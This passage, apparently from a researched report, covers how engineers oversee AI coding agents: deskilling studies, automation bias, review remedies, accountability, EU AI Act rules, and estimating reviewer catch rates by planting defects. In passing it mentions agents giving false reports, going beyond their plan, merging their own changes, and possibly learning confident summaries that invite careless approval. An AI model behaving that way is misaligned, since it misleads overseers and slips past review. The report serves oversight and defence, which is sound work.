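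| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
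| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people who had no AI. But the groups are tiny, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that the trial did not formally test where the effect was concentrated. People also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

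*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares other experiments that show the same pattern. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised people's later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mainly among those who used it to explain concepts. Liu and colleagues, in trials with 1,222 people, found that AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In both studies, people again chose how to use the help.

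Shen and Tamkin expect a bigger loss with coding agents than with their chat assistant, because users of agents spend less time thinking about what to ask. They did not test this. Their quiz also came straight after the task, so it doesn't show what either group would remember a month later.

Junior engineers may also be learning less from senior ones. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study, most participants said that learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, but they still asked about project conventions, business rules and how to structure a system. The answers to those remaining questions are probably more useful to someone who will supervise agents, but a senior engineer who hears fewer questions has fewer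 chances to notice what a junior doesn't understand.

### Whether existing skill fades

Shen and Tamkin's trial doesn't show what happens to an engineer who has debugged billing code for ten years and then stops. No study seems to have tested such engineers before and after they stopped, so the closest evidence comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen.

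A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, looked at 19 experienced doctors in Poland. It compared the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before their clinics introduced it and in the three months after. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The table shows how often a colonoscopy found at least one growth:

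| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the Polish study counted adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the Norwegian one counted growths of at least 5 mm. In Norway, neither group's results without AI changed significantly after a period of using it. The inexperienced doctors found more growths while using the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they kept none of that gain without it.

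The Norwegian result is compatible with the Polish one, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. However, a different mix of patients or the time of year could have caused the Polish drop. The results may also differ because the AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it.

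A doctor who uses this kind of AI still does the whole examination by hand, whereas an engineer with a coding agent may stop writing code altogether. That could make skills fade faster in software. But an engineer who reviews agents' work carefully still practises reading code, so the skills most at risk are probably writing code and tracking down errors.

### What an engineer still needs to know

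The effect of losing a skill depends on how much an engineer needs it to direct an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

An AI model rated each user's expertise in the task. By this standard, an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if she tells the agent exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must enforce. Users rated as novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, versus 5% to 7% for everyone else.

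Having a software job made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Anthropic concludes that competence in the subject brings most of the benefit and deep mastery adds only a little more.

These figures are weak evidence about oversight, because "verified success" means that a model judged the session successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved code. The faulty refund function would meet that standard. The ratings are also partly circular, because the model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way around. The study shows that knowing the subject helps people get work that looks finished from an agent, but not that it helps them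 notice when the work is wrong.

### Whether overseeing agents erodes the ability to do it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies are designing and deploying agents in a way that weakens people's ability to oversee them. In their account, users want the task finished but must also judge each step, with more material to review than anyone can read. Users cope by approving quickly, which gives them less practice in looking for evidence and doubting what they see. Over time, they become worse at the judgements that oversight requires. This extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who use agents.

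They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval more likely. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk and don't show it happening in a particular product.

The evidence for the rest of the argument is fairly good on tiredness and over-reliance but much thinner on lasting loss of skill, where it comes from self-reports and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. The evidence on developers comes largely from the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-wrote and which did not measure anyone's skill over time.

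As remedies, they recommend that companies building agents make people think at important moments, for example by asking what assumption an approval rests on, and save people's attention for decisions that need it. Companies using agents should provide breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI, and should drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. The recommendations also include reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work, so the engineer who ran the agent couldn't be the only reviewer.

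The best counterargument is that supervising agents takes different skills from writing code, so losing some of the old ones does little harm. Shen and Tamkin themselves expect remembering the exact form of a command to matter less than designing a system. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the questions that exposed the silent defects, such as whether a member can attend two classes, required no programming. Companies might also benefit more from spending money on automated checks than on rest and training. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the classifier outperformed people by a margin that rest and training are unlikely to close.

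Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the case for better tools, but answer that readers still need the energy and knowledge to question explanations. They are right, but it doesn't follow that every engineer must keep every skill. A company still needs people who can decide what a correct refund is, and people who can find the cause when the live system fails and the agent's repairs make it worse. It could reasonably let most of its engineers forget how to write database commands from memory, but it would be unwise to have fewer than two people who can debug its billing system without an agent, since one may be away.

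None of the experiments behind the following remedies involved a coding agent, so the size of their effect on code review is uncertain.

### Commit to a judgement first

People who form their own view before they see the AI's advice are less likely to follow it when it is wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others either made their own choice first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. Researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing functions* because they interrupt quick judgement and push people to think.

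When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time and chose correctly 8% of the time. With a forcing function, they followed it 48% of the time and chose correctly 27% of the time. People with no AI chose correctly on 49% of the same questions, so forcing functions reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, which suggests that a delay may work about as well as writing down an answer.

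Forcing made no significant difference over all the questions combined, including those where the AI was right. It may have led people to reject some good advice as well as bad, which would be an acceptable trade for billing code. People also found the forcing designs more complex, and the less they liked or trusted a design, the better they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Only people who enjoy mentally demanding work clearly benefited when choosing the best overall replacement.

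The shop could apply this by hiding the agent's summary and any AI review until the reviewer has written down one case that might break the change and the correct result for that case. At the pay, fault rate and losses assumed earlier, spending two minutes on this costs $3 and pays off if it raises the share of faults found by more than 3 percentage points. The team should use it only for risky changes, because reviewers who had to do it 30 times a day would probably start copying their previous answer.

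### Experience failures in training

Warning people that automation can fail does much less to keep them attentive than letting them see it fail. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail. During training, about half of them also saw it miss two faults out of ten, while it worked perfectly for the rest.

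The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The first time it failed to raise an alarm, 80% of those who had only been warned failed to catch the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen failures in training. At the second missed alarm, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from one failure on the job what the others had learned in training. Learning this way does little harm in a simulation, but it could be expensive in a billing system. With only 23 students, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap at the first missed alarm is too large to put down to chance.

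The training did not make students less likely to follow wrong advice. When the aid misdiagnosed a fault, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the two groups. A fifth of these students had looked at all the information that proved the diagnosis wrong. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, the aid gave false diagnoses during training, and students then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful for missed alarms. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training doesn't prevent automation bias, but the right kind of training did reduce omissions, which partly qualifies that conclusion.

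Training for reviewers should therefore include every kind of failure they need to catch. The shop could collect old pull requests in which the code passed its tests but was wrong, the agent's report was false, or the agent went beyond the plan. These would be mixed with sound ones, and each engineer would review the set and learn right afterwards what they had missed. An hour of this costs $90 per person, plus preparation time.

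The closest evidence with a coding agent comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants caught more defects after seeing their first results, though practice may explain part of the gain. Nobody knows how long such gains last, and the extra care that follows a visible failure may fade within a task or two. A short session every few months is probably better than one long course.

### Do some of the work by hand

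Taking over a task for a few minutes can make people better at monitoring it afterwards. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used the same kind of flight simulation as the earlier cockpit experiments, with an automated system monitoring the engine gauges. For the first 40 minutes, all groups were poor at noticing when the automation failed. Some people then monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes before the automation took over again. After that, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had used it throughout.

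Handing the task back only to people who had monitored poorly worked as well as handing it back to everyone, so in principle a team could save the time of those who are still alert. The manual work took ten minutes of the 90-minute experiment, or about 11%. Since the benefit appeared within the same experiment, it is evidence about attention. It doesn't show that occasional manual work preserves a skill for years, though it's reasonable to expect that using a skill helps to keep it.

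For an engineer, the equivalent of ten minutes at the gauges might be tracing a refund through the billing code before reviewing the agent's change to it. To keep up debugging skill, the engineer could also fix one real bug a week without AI. If this took two hours, it would use 5% of a 40-hour week and cost $180. The bug should be in code that the engineer reviews, so that the engineer also learns how the system currently behaves.

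People may not stick to such a rule voluntarily. In the first of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite stricter warnings. They were paid online participants with little reason to care about learning Trio, but an engineer with a deadline has an even stronger reason to break the rule. A manager who wants unaided practice has to schedule time for it and take other work away.

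An engineer with no time for manual work can at least ask the agent to explain unfamiliar code, then predict what the code will do with a new input. In the trial, people who asked follow-up questions took 4.5 minutes longer on average than those who handed over everything. That is about $7 of an engineer's time, which is worth spending if the questions caused even part of the much higher quiz scores.

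### Take breaks and rotate the work

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts for long or high-stakes work, and rotation between tasks or between working with and without AI. They don't test any of these. The lower refusal rate late in Anthropic's test sessions is a reason to try breaks, but the test did not compare people who took breaks with people who didn't.

Breaks are cheap enough to try without much evidence that they work. A ten-minute break every hour costs $15 and leaves time for five ten-minute reviews. At the fault rate and losses assumed earlier, those five changes carry $500 in expected losses, so the break pays for itself if it raises the catch rate by 3 percentage points. The engineer has to stop judging agents' work during the break, since approving another agent's prompts gives no rest.

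Rotation is riskier because a new reviewer may be more attentive but know the code less well. An engineer new to the billing code may be alert but not know that two support workers can open the same payment. The shop could have the newcomer review billing changes alongside the engineer who knows the code, and let the newcomer approve changes alone only after finding faults in the code themselves. This doubles the review time for a few weeks but gives the shop a second person who can debug the billing system.

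## Who answers for the work, and how to measure oversight

Once the shop has two people who can review its billing code, its manager must still decide which of them is responsible for a given change. The agent can't be held responsible, and its maker usually won't accept responsibility. In the essay *Someone still has to sign it*, Randall, a practitioner, points out that several large AI providers will defend customers against intellectual-property claims over generated code, but none will cover the cost of incorrect code.

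### One name on each change

The engineer who gives the agent a task should normally answer for the change, because that engineer chose the instruction, the limits and the tests. Whoever approves the pull request answers for letting it in. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are two standards that business customers use to judge a supplier's controls. According to Randall, auditors applying them want a named person on the change and a different named person on the approval, and they don't ask who or what typed the code. If an agent merges a change under a shared account, the change fails the audit because nobody is answerable for it.

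People seem to check more when they know they will have to answer for a decision. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable made more effort to verify and showed less automation bias. Accountability can only have this effect if people know about it in advance, so the manager should name the person responsible before the run, not after a failure.

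The named person also has to understand the change. The same paper proposes that auditors at AI laboratories pick a piece of work and have the people responsible explain it without AI help, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. If they can't, any release that depends on the work stops until they can, but the failure doesn't count against them in performance reviews. The proposal is untested, but a shop could try a ten-minute version on merged changes chosen at random. If nobody can explain a share *f* of the changes, the chance that *n* audits find at least one of them is

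1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If *f* is 25%, nine audits have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one. They would cost $270 for two people's time, at the $90 an hour assumed earlier. If *f* is 5%, it takes 45 audits to have the same chance.

### When a second person should approve

A second reviewer is worth paying for when a fault would be expensive. In the earlier example, a $15 review finds 40% of faults, and 2% of changes are faulty. If two reviewers miss faults independently, together they find 64%. The extra 24 percentage points are worth about $218 on a billing change, where a fault costs $45,500, but only $2.40 on a minor screen, where a fault costs $500. The real gain is probably smaller because the two may overlook the same things, or each may rely on the other.

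GitHub builds this separation into its own agent. According to Randall, the agent can't approve or merge its own pull request, and the engineer who assigned the task can't approve it either. Other agents may act with an engineer's credentials, and then only the repository's settings stop them from merging. In August 2026, GitHub still used a single permission for adding and merging code. A manager should therefore confirm that the repository requires an approval for billing changes, since an agent may otherwise be able to merge them alone.

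Few pull requests by coding agents on public projects in 2025 involved more than one person. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) analysed 25,264 pull requests that three coding agents produced in 2,361 popular repositories between May and July 2025. In 78.9% of cases, one person both reviewed the work and committed changes to it. (The paper's counts, 19,488 out of 25,264, give 77.1%.) In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the work and only the agent committed code. More than one person took part in the remaining 11.3%.

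"Reviewed" probably overstates how closely people checked the work here. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports a formal review on only 24.2% of the 33,596 pull requests from which Raida and Hou drew their sample. That is about 8,100, so at least 11,000 of their 19,488 cases had no formal review. In such a case, the one person involved may have done little more than merge the agent's work.

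Companies may well do better, because an engineer there usually has colleagues to ask and may have auditors who require it. Many public projects have only one active maintainer. In Raida and Hou's sample, projects with five contributors or fewer averaged 50 agent pull requests each, compared with six or seven for larger projects, so very small teams strongly affect the total. But one person working alone was also the most common arrangement in large projects, so a lack of colleagues can't be the whole explanation.

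Inexperience with the code is another reason to require a second approval. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) found that peripheral developers, who contribute to a project only occasionally, were more likely than its core developers to merge agents' pull requests without running the automated checks.

### Authority to refuse, and targets that allow it

A reviewer who can't delay a release has little reason to look for problems in it. Randall notes that approvers take the blame if a change breaks something and gain nothing if it doesn't. A team's manager can improve these incentives by making a reviewer's refusal stand until a named manager overrules it in writing. That named manager then answers for the consequences, and the reviewer doesn't have to win an argument with a colleague who is impatient to finish.

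Output targets can undo this. An engineer who spends two hours of an eight-hour day reviewing other people's changes has a quarter less time for their own, and looks less productive if the company counts only merged pull requests. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) describes how Uber measured AI's effect on its engineers. Uber reported that heavy AI users produced 52% more pull requests than lighter users, and did not mention product quality.

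A company that wants an output target could set one for the whole team, so that reviewing a colleague's change counts towards it, and another for review, as He and colleagues recommend. Paying reviewers for each fault they find would be a mistake, because they could earn more by objecting to trivial things. Speed targets for review are worse, since the quickest way to meet them is to approve every change.

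### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to give its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

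The bias clause requires little more than awareness, but most of the students who had only been told that their automated aid could fail still missed its first failure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also points out that Article 14 doesn't clearly specify how much understanding an overseer needs. A company could probably comply even if its reviewers missed most faults.

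An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

An ordinary coding agent at an online shop is very unlikely to be high-risk, because writing software is not one of the listed uses. A software team could still come under the Act in two ways. If an agent helps to build a high-risk system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, the finished system has to meet Article 14 whoever wrote the code. The list also includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, so a manager who used an AI tool to score engineers on their reviews might be using a high-risk system.

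### Why the usual figures are weak evidence

Most teams can easily look up how often reviewers approve changes, how long reviews take and how many comments people leave. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used all three to look for complacency. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on public GitHub projects, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025:

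| Measure | Earlier reviews | Later reviews | If reviewers had become careless | If they had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share approved | 30.1% | 36.8% | They let more faults through | The agents made fewer faults |
| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | They looked less closely | They found less to object to |
| Typical time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | They put the work off | They had a longer queue |

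(The comment figures compare the first and last tenths of people's reviews, and the others compare the first and second halves.)

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also had the largest drop in comments. Reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents, they argue, would have kept inspecting as closely as before. But better code could produce the same pattern without any drop in inspection, because a reviewer who reads every line of a better pull request will also approve more and comment less.

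They also found that approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell while approval of agents' rose. This makes general leniency an unlikely explanation, but improvement in the agents could explain it. A direct measure of the quality of agents' code would settle the question, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't have one.

Reviewers' confidence is no better a guide, because people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were nearly as confident about the defects they missed as about those they caught.

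### Estimating a catch rate with planted defects

To know what share of faults reviewers catch, a manager has to know how many faults there were. Planting some makes that possible:

1. Someone who won't review the change adds a defect to it before the pull request opens. For example, they remove the check that stops a second refund.
2. They record the defect, and an input that reveals it, in a list that reviewers can't open.
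3. They set a block that prevents the change from merging, even after approval.
4. The reviewer works as usual.
5. The planter counts the defect as found only if the reviewer identified it.
6. They remove the defect if it is still there, confirm that the code matches the original, rerun the automated checks and lift the block.

The fifth step matters because a reviewer may reject a change for an unrelated reason. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) accounted for this in a test of automated checks and AI reviewers. The researchers planted 65 defects, and the checks and the main AI reviewer together stopped 64. That reviewer rejected 46 of them, and in 44 cases its stated reason was the planted defect. The researchers also submitted 69 changes with no planted defect. Among the AI models compared as reviewers, the three that found the most defects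 also wrongly rejected the largest number of sound changes. A team should likewise count needless objections, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything could get the best score.

Anthropic's test with planted commands used much the same method on human approvals, but no study seems to have tried it on human reviewers in a company's everyday work. The arithmetic, at least, is well understood. Suppose the shop plants 20 defects in three months and reviewers find eight. The estimated catch rate is 8 / 20 = 40%, but with so few plants, luck could have moved the result a long way in either direction. A 95% interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. (A method that produces such intervals captures the true rate about 95 times in 100.) The Wilson method, which works well for small samples, gives these:

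| Planted | Found | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| 50 | 20 | 40% | 28% to 54% |
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 31% to 50% |
| 400 | 160 | 40% | 35% to 45% |

For larger samples, the margin on either side is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the catch rate and *n* the number of plants. A margin of ten percentage points takes about 100 plants, and halving the margin takes four times as many. Tracking changes is harder. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 40% to 30%, the shop would need about 350 plants before the fall and 350 after it.

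Twenty planted faults are still useful for describing a team. A manager who believed that reviewers caught 90% of faults would learn that this is almost certainly wrong. But 20 are too few to rank five engineers, because each would get only four, and an engineer who finds two of four could have a true catch rate anywhere from 15% to 85%.

The result also depends on which defects the planter chooses. Some defects are much easier to find than others, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, so a team could appear to improve just because this quarter's planted defects were easier. It is better to copy faults that have reached users and keep the mix the same each quarter.

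Planting many defects can change the catch rate it is meant to measure. The team of five that opens 30 pull requests a day opens about 1,950 in three months, and at a fault rate of 2%, about 39 of them are faulty. Adding 100 faulty pull requests would raise the faulty share to about 7%. If people find common faults more easily than rare ones, the measured catch rate will be higher than the rate before planting began. That makes the measurement less accurate, but it also means the team will catch more of its real faults as long as the planting continues.

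### Keeping plants safe and fair

The worst outcome would be a planted defect reaching customers. The merge block is the main protection, and two people should have the list in case one is away. Planters should avoid any code that a team can release without a merge. An unmerged change can also do harm if a colleague builds on it or another agent copies the mistake, so each plant should stay in place for a day or two at most.

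Reviewers can agree to the scheme without knowing where the plants are. The manager should announce it before it starts, explain who will see the results, and keep those results out of pay and promotion decisions. The small numbers are reason enough to keep them out. People who fear the score will also warn each other about plants, and some will object to anything odd in case it is one. Secret planting would avoid some of these reactions, but reviewers who discovered it might never trust the manager or the figures again.

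Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted defects. A defect that a person adds by hand may differ in style from the agent's code, or appear in the pull request's history as a separate edit. Having an agent write the whole change, with the defect specified in its instructions, would remove both clues. The manager can check this by mixing changes that contain planted defects with ordinary ones and showing them to an engineer who isn't reviewing them. If the engineer can pick out the planted changes without finding the defects, the reviewers can too.

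Some reviewers may mistake a real fault for a planted one and assume that someone will remove it. To prevent this, everyone must report every suspected fault the same way, and nobody should reveal that a fault was planted until the reviewer has given a decision.

### Counting faults that reach users

The shop needs to compare its catch rate for planted defects with what happens to real ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for each piece of AI-generated work, what kind of human review it had, how serious any defects were, and whether they were found during review, between review and release, or after release. The shop could keep the same record for every billing change.

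Suppose reviewers find eight real faults in the same three months that they find 40% of the planted ones. If real faults are about as hard to spot as planted ones, there were about 8 / 0.4 = 20 real faults, so reviewers missed 12. With the interval of 22% to 61%, they could have missed anywhere from 5 to 29. If customers have reported only three, most of the others may not have been noticed yet, or the planted faults may have been harder to find than the real ones.

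Without the planted faults, the record would look much better. Reviewers found eight faults and customers found three, which suggests a catch rate of 73%. That rate will fall as more faults surface, so the shop should count each fault in the quarter when the change that caused it was merged, and keep revising the old figures.

Counts of escaped faults are also slow to show that review has got worse. In the earlier example, halving the catch rate raised escaped faults only from 12 to 16, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between two quarters about half the time. Randall makes a similar complaint and adds that teams often can't trace a fault to a particular change. He still recommends that teams start the record now and compare agents' changes with people's.

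Such a comparison is fair only if the agent and human changes are alike. Otherwise agents might look safer merely because engineers give them the easy jobs. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared the repairs that merged code later needed, using 9,750 agent pull requests and 4,027 human ones from the same 810 repositories and the same period, with a limit on the number of human pull requests from each project. A company could set up its own comparison the same way within one part of its code.

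### Whether agents are what makes reviews less thorough

Even a clear decline in review wouldn't prove that agents caused it. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents began contributing there, using 11 measures of coding, testing and review. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive afterward, which on its own looks like complacency.

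The study also followed 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, a design called *difference-in-differences*. Researchers measure the change over time in each group, then subtract the change in the comparison group from the change in the group of interest. The remainder is the estimated effect. With invented figures, it works like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
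| Comments per ten reviews, projects with agents | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Comments per ten reviews, projects without agents | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| Estimated effect of agents | | | 0 |

Awan found that reviews changed in the same ways in the comparison projects, and concluded that wider trends in software development explain the decline better than agents do. Testing improved on all three measures and pull request descriptions grew by 76.8%, both larger changes than in the comparison group. But agents write tests and long descriptions easily, so part of that improvement may be the agents' work rather than the developers'.

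The result weakens the argument that quicker and shorter reviews prove agents breed complacency. Yu and colleagues studied only projects with agents, so they couldn't see whether reviewers in other projects were changing too. The two studies' findings also partly conflict, because Yu and colleagues saw reviewers become stricter with people's code, while Awan saw reviews become more permissive even in projects without agents.

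But the design can only detect an effect that differs between the groups. By 2025, many developers in the comparison projects were probably using AI editors or chat assistants that left no trace in a pull request. If AI tools made people in both groups less careful, the subtraction would cancel out the effect. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) handles this better by comparing projects that adopted agents with others that had shown the same earlier use of AI editors. It found greater risks to maintainability after projects adopted agents, but that finding is about the state of the code, not how carefully anyone reviewed it.

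With only 228 developers in the comparison group, the study could also have missed a modest effect on review. Reviews became faster and less detailed, whatever the cause, but the study didn't measure how many faults they missed. Planting the same defects in similar projects with and without agents would be a more direct test.
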